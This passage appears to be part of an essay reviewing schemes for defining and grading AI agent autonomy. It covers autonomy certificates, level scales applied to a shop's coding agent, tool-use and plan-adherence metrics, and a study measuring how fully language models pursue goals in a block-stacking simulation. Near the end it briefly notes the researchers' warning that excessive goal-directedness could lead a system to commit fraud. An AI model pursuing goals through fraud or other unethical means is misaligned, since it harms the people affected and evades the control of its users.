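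The paper proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent can operate. Each certificate would apply to a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. Requiring renewal is sensible because a new tool can change when an agent needs to ask for approval.

However, a difference of one level can matter very little. In one of the paper's examples, a level 5 agent earns money by itself, while a level 4 agent needs a simple approval from its user to do so. A safety test that counted only unaided success would rate the level 4 agent as safer, although the risks are similar if the user is likely to click "yes".

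### One coding agent, three settings

Suppose an online shop uses a coding agent that can plan a repair, edit files and run commands. The shop can run the agent on a test copy of its website or on the live site. It can also let the agent work alone or require an engineer to approve every edit and command. The grades below are inferences from the two schemes.

| Setting | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Total | User's role |
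|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy, with approvals | A.3, E.2, GC.4, G.3 | 12 | Approver (level 4) |
| Test copy, without approvals | A.4, E.2, GC.4, G.3 | 13 | Observer (level 5) |
| Live website, with approvals | A.3, E.3, GC.4, G.3 | 13 | Approver (level 4) |

The unsupervised agent on a test copy and the supervised agent on the live website both total 13, so someone who saw only the total couldn't tell which safeguards to use. The worst likely result on the test copy is that somebody has to make a new copy. On the live website, one careless approval could delete customers' orders. The shop would want to isolate the unsupervised agent from other systems, and to have backups and careful reviewers for the supervised one.

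Adding the grades is also invalid, because the levels only rank systems. There is no reason to think that the step from A.3 to A.4 is as large as the step from E.2 to E.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add them. If someone did, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 13 and the Waymo car 14, although Claude mostly produces text and code and the car drives among pedestrians.

The user's role is also a single score, and it doesn't distinguish the test copy from the live website. It is level 4 on both because the engineer does the same job. The efficacy grade does change, although E.3 is a generous reading for the live website. If direct control of real software counts as acting in a physical environment, the grade would be E.4.

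A single grade for a whole product can be just as misleading as a yes-or-no definition. Staufer and colleagues place HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents, at levels 1 to 3 while a customer designs an agent and at level 5 once that agent runs automatically. They place ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. They also note that when the same chat window is used both to answer questions and to act on websites, users may not expect a request to have real consequences.

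The numbers on the two scales don't match either. Staufer and colleagues treat A.3 as equivalent to level 2, where the user is a collaborator. The coding agent with approvals fits A.3, but its user is an approver, which is level 4 on the other scale. A regulator who wrote "level 3 and above" into a rule would have to name the scale.

### Is the agent loop a difference in kind?

Osmond and Jego reject levels of autonomy altogether. They argue that a language model becomes agentic when a programmer puts it in an agent loop. Removing a chatbot's human supervisor doesn't make it agentic, because it still only writes text. They object to the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" in the EU AI Act because they think it puts a chatbot and a system that operates other software on the same scale, differing only in how much a person is involved.

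This criticism is fair for the lowest user role, the operator. A chatbot with no tools and a coding agent that waits for each command can both be at level 1, so a regulator can't tell from the level alone which of them could delete a file.

But systems that have the loop can still differ in their permissions, running time and oversight. Suppose one invoice system can only look up purchase orders, stops after three calls and shows its findings to an accountant, while another can pay up to £50,000 and runs for a month without asking anyone. An insurer would charge very different premiums for the two because of these differences. Osmond and Jego themselves want regulators to examine permissions. They also describe one kind of system as "highly agentic" and another as having "very limited real-world agency", which implies that agency comes in degrees.

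The loop is not a very sharp boundary either. If a programmer limits it to one pass, the model makes one tool call and stops. With a limit of two, the model can use the first result to choose the second call. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, include the loop as one step on a scale of who controls a program:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
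2. The model picks one of several prepared paths.
3. The model chooses a tool and fills in the details of the call.
4. The model decides whether to continue and what to do next, which requires a loop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

A system can be dangerous before it runs in a loop, since a single call at the third step of Mitchell and colleagues' scale could delete a database. The scale also barely accounts for human approval. The shop's coding agent writes and runs code in all three settings, so it would appear to reach the fifth step even when an engineer checks every command. However, the paper's text is narrower than its table and reserves "fully autonomous" for systems that can write and run code beyond predefined constraints.

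Ordinary people's judgements may also have a threshold, though in a different place. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 people a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. The participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much the system and its user had each caused the loss.

| Who chose what | AI system | User |
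|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 62 | 82 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI system the method | 80 | 51 |
| The AI system chose both | 78 | 48 |

The ratings changed sharply once the system chose the method, but letting it choose the goal too made no significant difference. This evidence comes from three versions of one story, and it concerns blame rather than engineering. Still, it suggests that a jury might not see the system as playing a larger part in the harm with each added level of autonomy.

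The graded schemes also contain thresholds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that a system with no goal, or no ability to influence its environment, is not an agent. They apply this rule inconsistently, since their efficacy scale also describes an "AI agent" that can only observe. Staufer and colleagues turned the autonomy scale into a yes-or-no test by including only systems at A.3 or above.

Any law or index has to draw a line somewhere, but grades allow different lines for different duties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for a system at A.1, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. A legislator could also require spending limits for every system that can make payments, however autonomous it is. Under a yes-or-no definition, all these duties would apply to the same set of systems.

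### Can anyone measure the dimensions?

Grades are useful only if two testers would give the same system roughly the same ones. In September 2026, Lassiter and Bent published a compendium that sorts existing tests under Bent's five dimensions. One of them is the Tool Dexterity Index, which AlShikh and colleagues proposed in 2025:

index = sum of tool-use scores / number of opportunities to use a tool.

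The best use of a tool scores +1, ignoring a better tool scores −0.5, and misusing a tool scores −1. Suppose the invoice system makes ten calls, each at a separate opportunity. Six are the best available. In two, it searches old emails for a price when it could have looked up the purchase order. In the last two, it sends a harmless but badly formed request. The index is

(6 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) + 2 × (−1)) / 10 = 3/10 = 0.3.

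The fixed workflow, which always reads, looks up and pays, could score a perfect 1 on ordinary invoices because its programmer chose the right tools. Foster would say that the workflow is not an agent and that the system that scored 0.3 is. The index measures how skilfully a system uses tools, and an agent can use them badly.

It is also a poor measure of danger. If the invoice system makes nine perfect calls and then pays £20,000 to a fraudster, it scores (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, much better than the system whose mistakes were harmless.

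Plan adherence, another measure in the compendium, can penalise a system for selecting its own actions. It compares each step with the step at the same position in a reference plan. If the plan is "read, look up the order, pay" and the model reads the invoice, checks an unfamiliar supplier, looks up the order and then pays, only its first step matches, so it scores one-third. The fixed workflow scores 1. The measure is useful for finding departures from a required procedure, but a higher score should not be treated as evidence that a system is more of an agent.

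Some measures also fit poorly under their headings. Lassiter and Bent place the "cognitive efficiency score" under learning and adaptation. The score is the amount of text a system generates plus an allowance for its tool calls, divided by the number of tasks completed. A program that never learns could do very well on it. To measure learning, a tester would have to compare the system's early attempts with later ones.

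Efficacy is no easier to measure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment measure, and they divide a scale from 0 to 1 into thirds for minor, intermediate and comprehensive impact. But empowerment is measured in bits and has no general upper limit, so somebody would first have to choose a maximum to fit it to that scale. The result still wouldn't show whether the effects mattered. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their efficacy grades heuristics and say that a precise assessment requires knowledge of the particular system and sector.

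*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent alone. If the agent fails, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it passes. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to pass.

This procedure undermines the paper's distinction between autonomy and capability. An agent that never consults anyone but is bad at its job would fail without help and receive a lower level, even though its design lets the user only watch. The same agent could be at level 5 on easy tasks and level 2 on hard ones. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which a buyer would want to know. To find out how much control the user has, a tester should try to interrupt the agent, reject its actions and change its plan.

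### Measuring how hard a model tries

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a better way to separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a goal it has been given. Their measure is

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*ₘ − *R*₀).

*R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*ₘ is the best average result the model could achieve with its abilities. A score of 1 means the model made full use of those abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

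The tests took place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. Averaging several readings gives a better estimate.

To find *R*ₘ, Everitt and colleagues asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated thousands of towers built by a model that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones average 17, and the model's real towers average 16. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A model with larger errors, whose simulated and real towers both average 16, scores 1 because it did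 as well as its errors allowed.

In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the longer text in the larger tasks did not explain the drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

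The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a property of the model and not just of one puzzle. Instructions had a limited effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still worse than its measuring ability allowed.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks goals. Its developer may have trained it to answer briefly and finish quickly, and taking one measurement per block serves that aim well. Everitt and colleagues measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and they used a single simulated world. They left out models that reason at length before answering because those models often invented the simulation's responses. All eight models tested are now old, so the method is more useful today than the scores.

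Even a perfect score would not show that something is an agent. A short script that measures every block ten times and stacks the two with the highest averages would score about 1, since it always does everything it can. Everitt and colleagues also warn that too much goal-directedness could lead a system to use unsafe or unethical means, such as committing fraud to make money.

### Redefine the word, loosen it or drop it?

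Bent wants researchers to redefine "agent" with her minimum requirements and then report which dimensions they are studying and to what degree. She asks benchmark makers to do the same. Critics say that five dimensions oversimplify complex systems. She replies that others can add dimensions and that her scheme isn't binary, although her minimum requirements are.

Other critics doubt that anyone could impose new terminology on a large and scattered field. Bent answers that she doesn't want to enforce her scheme and that researchers will adopt it if they find it useful. That is realistic, but a voluntary scheme can't guarantee that two papers use "agent" in the same sense. Her advice about reporting would help even if nobody accepted her definition, because readers could still see what each system could do.

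Ng prefers a loose boundary. In a 2024 post that Bent quotes, he describes a "gray zone" between prompting a model once, which clearly doesn't make it an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps. Engineers can call everything in between "agentic" to some degree and get on with their work. This works in conversation, where people can ask each other what they mean, but not in a contract. "Agentic" is also no longer a neutral alternative, since some official texts use it only for groups of coordinated agents.

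Gardner and Baulin (2025) argue in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* that AI research should move away from the concept of an agent. They call ordinary tools "non-agentic", systems that only give the impression of pursuing goals by themselves "agentic", and systems that produce and maintain themselves "agential". At present, arguably only living things are agential. They argue that words such as "belief" and "planning" reflect how people think about people, and add nothing to the mathematics of what a language model computes. They want researchers to study whole systems, models of the world, and how physical materials can compute, instead of agents.

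They are right that many definitions of "agent" are hard to test, as the difficulty of measuring the dimensions shows. But their own categories depend on impressions. The fixed invoice workflow might move from "non-agentic" to "agentic" if a designer made it announce "I've checked this invoice for you", even though it would handle invoices exactly as before. Describing a system's mathematical operations also doesn't help an accountant who wants to know whether it will pay a suspicious invoice. Their proposal may be good advice for researchers looking for new kinds of AI, but people who buy or regulate existing systems would still need a name for them.

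Willison's working definition, a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, is the most practical of these proposals for current software because an engineer can usually check for the loop and the tools by reading the code. The definition leaves out thermostats and most game-playing programs, so reinforcement-learning researchers would still need their older sense of the word. It also makes no distinction between a program that can only search the web and one that can empty a bank account. A profile can show that difference, as long as it lists what each tool can change and who must approve its use, and doesn't reduce this information to a single number.
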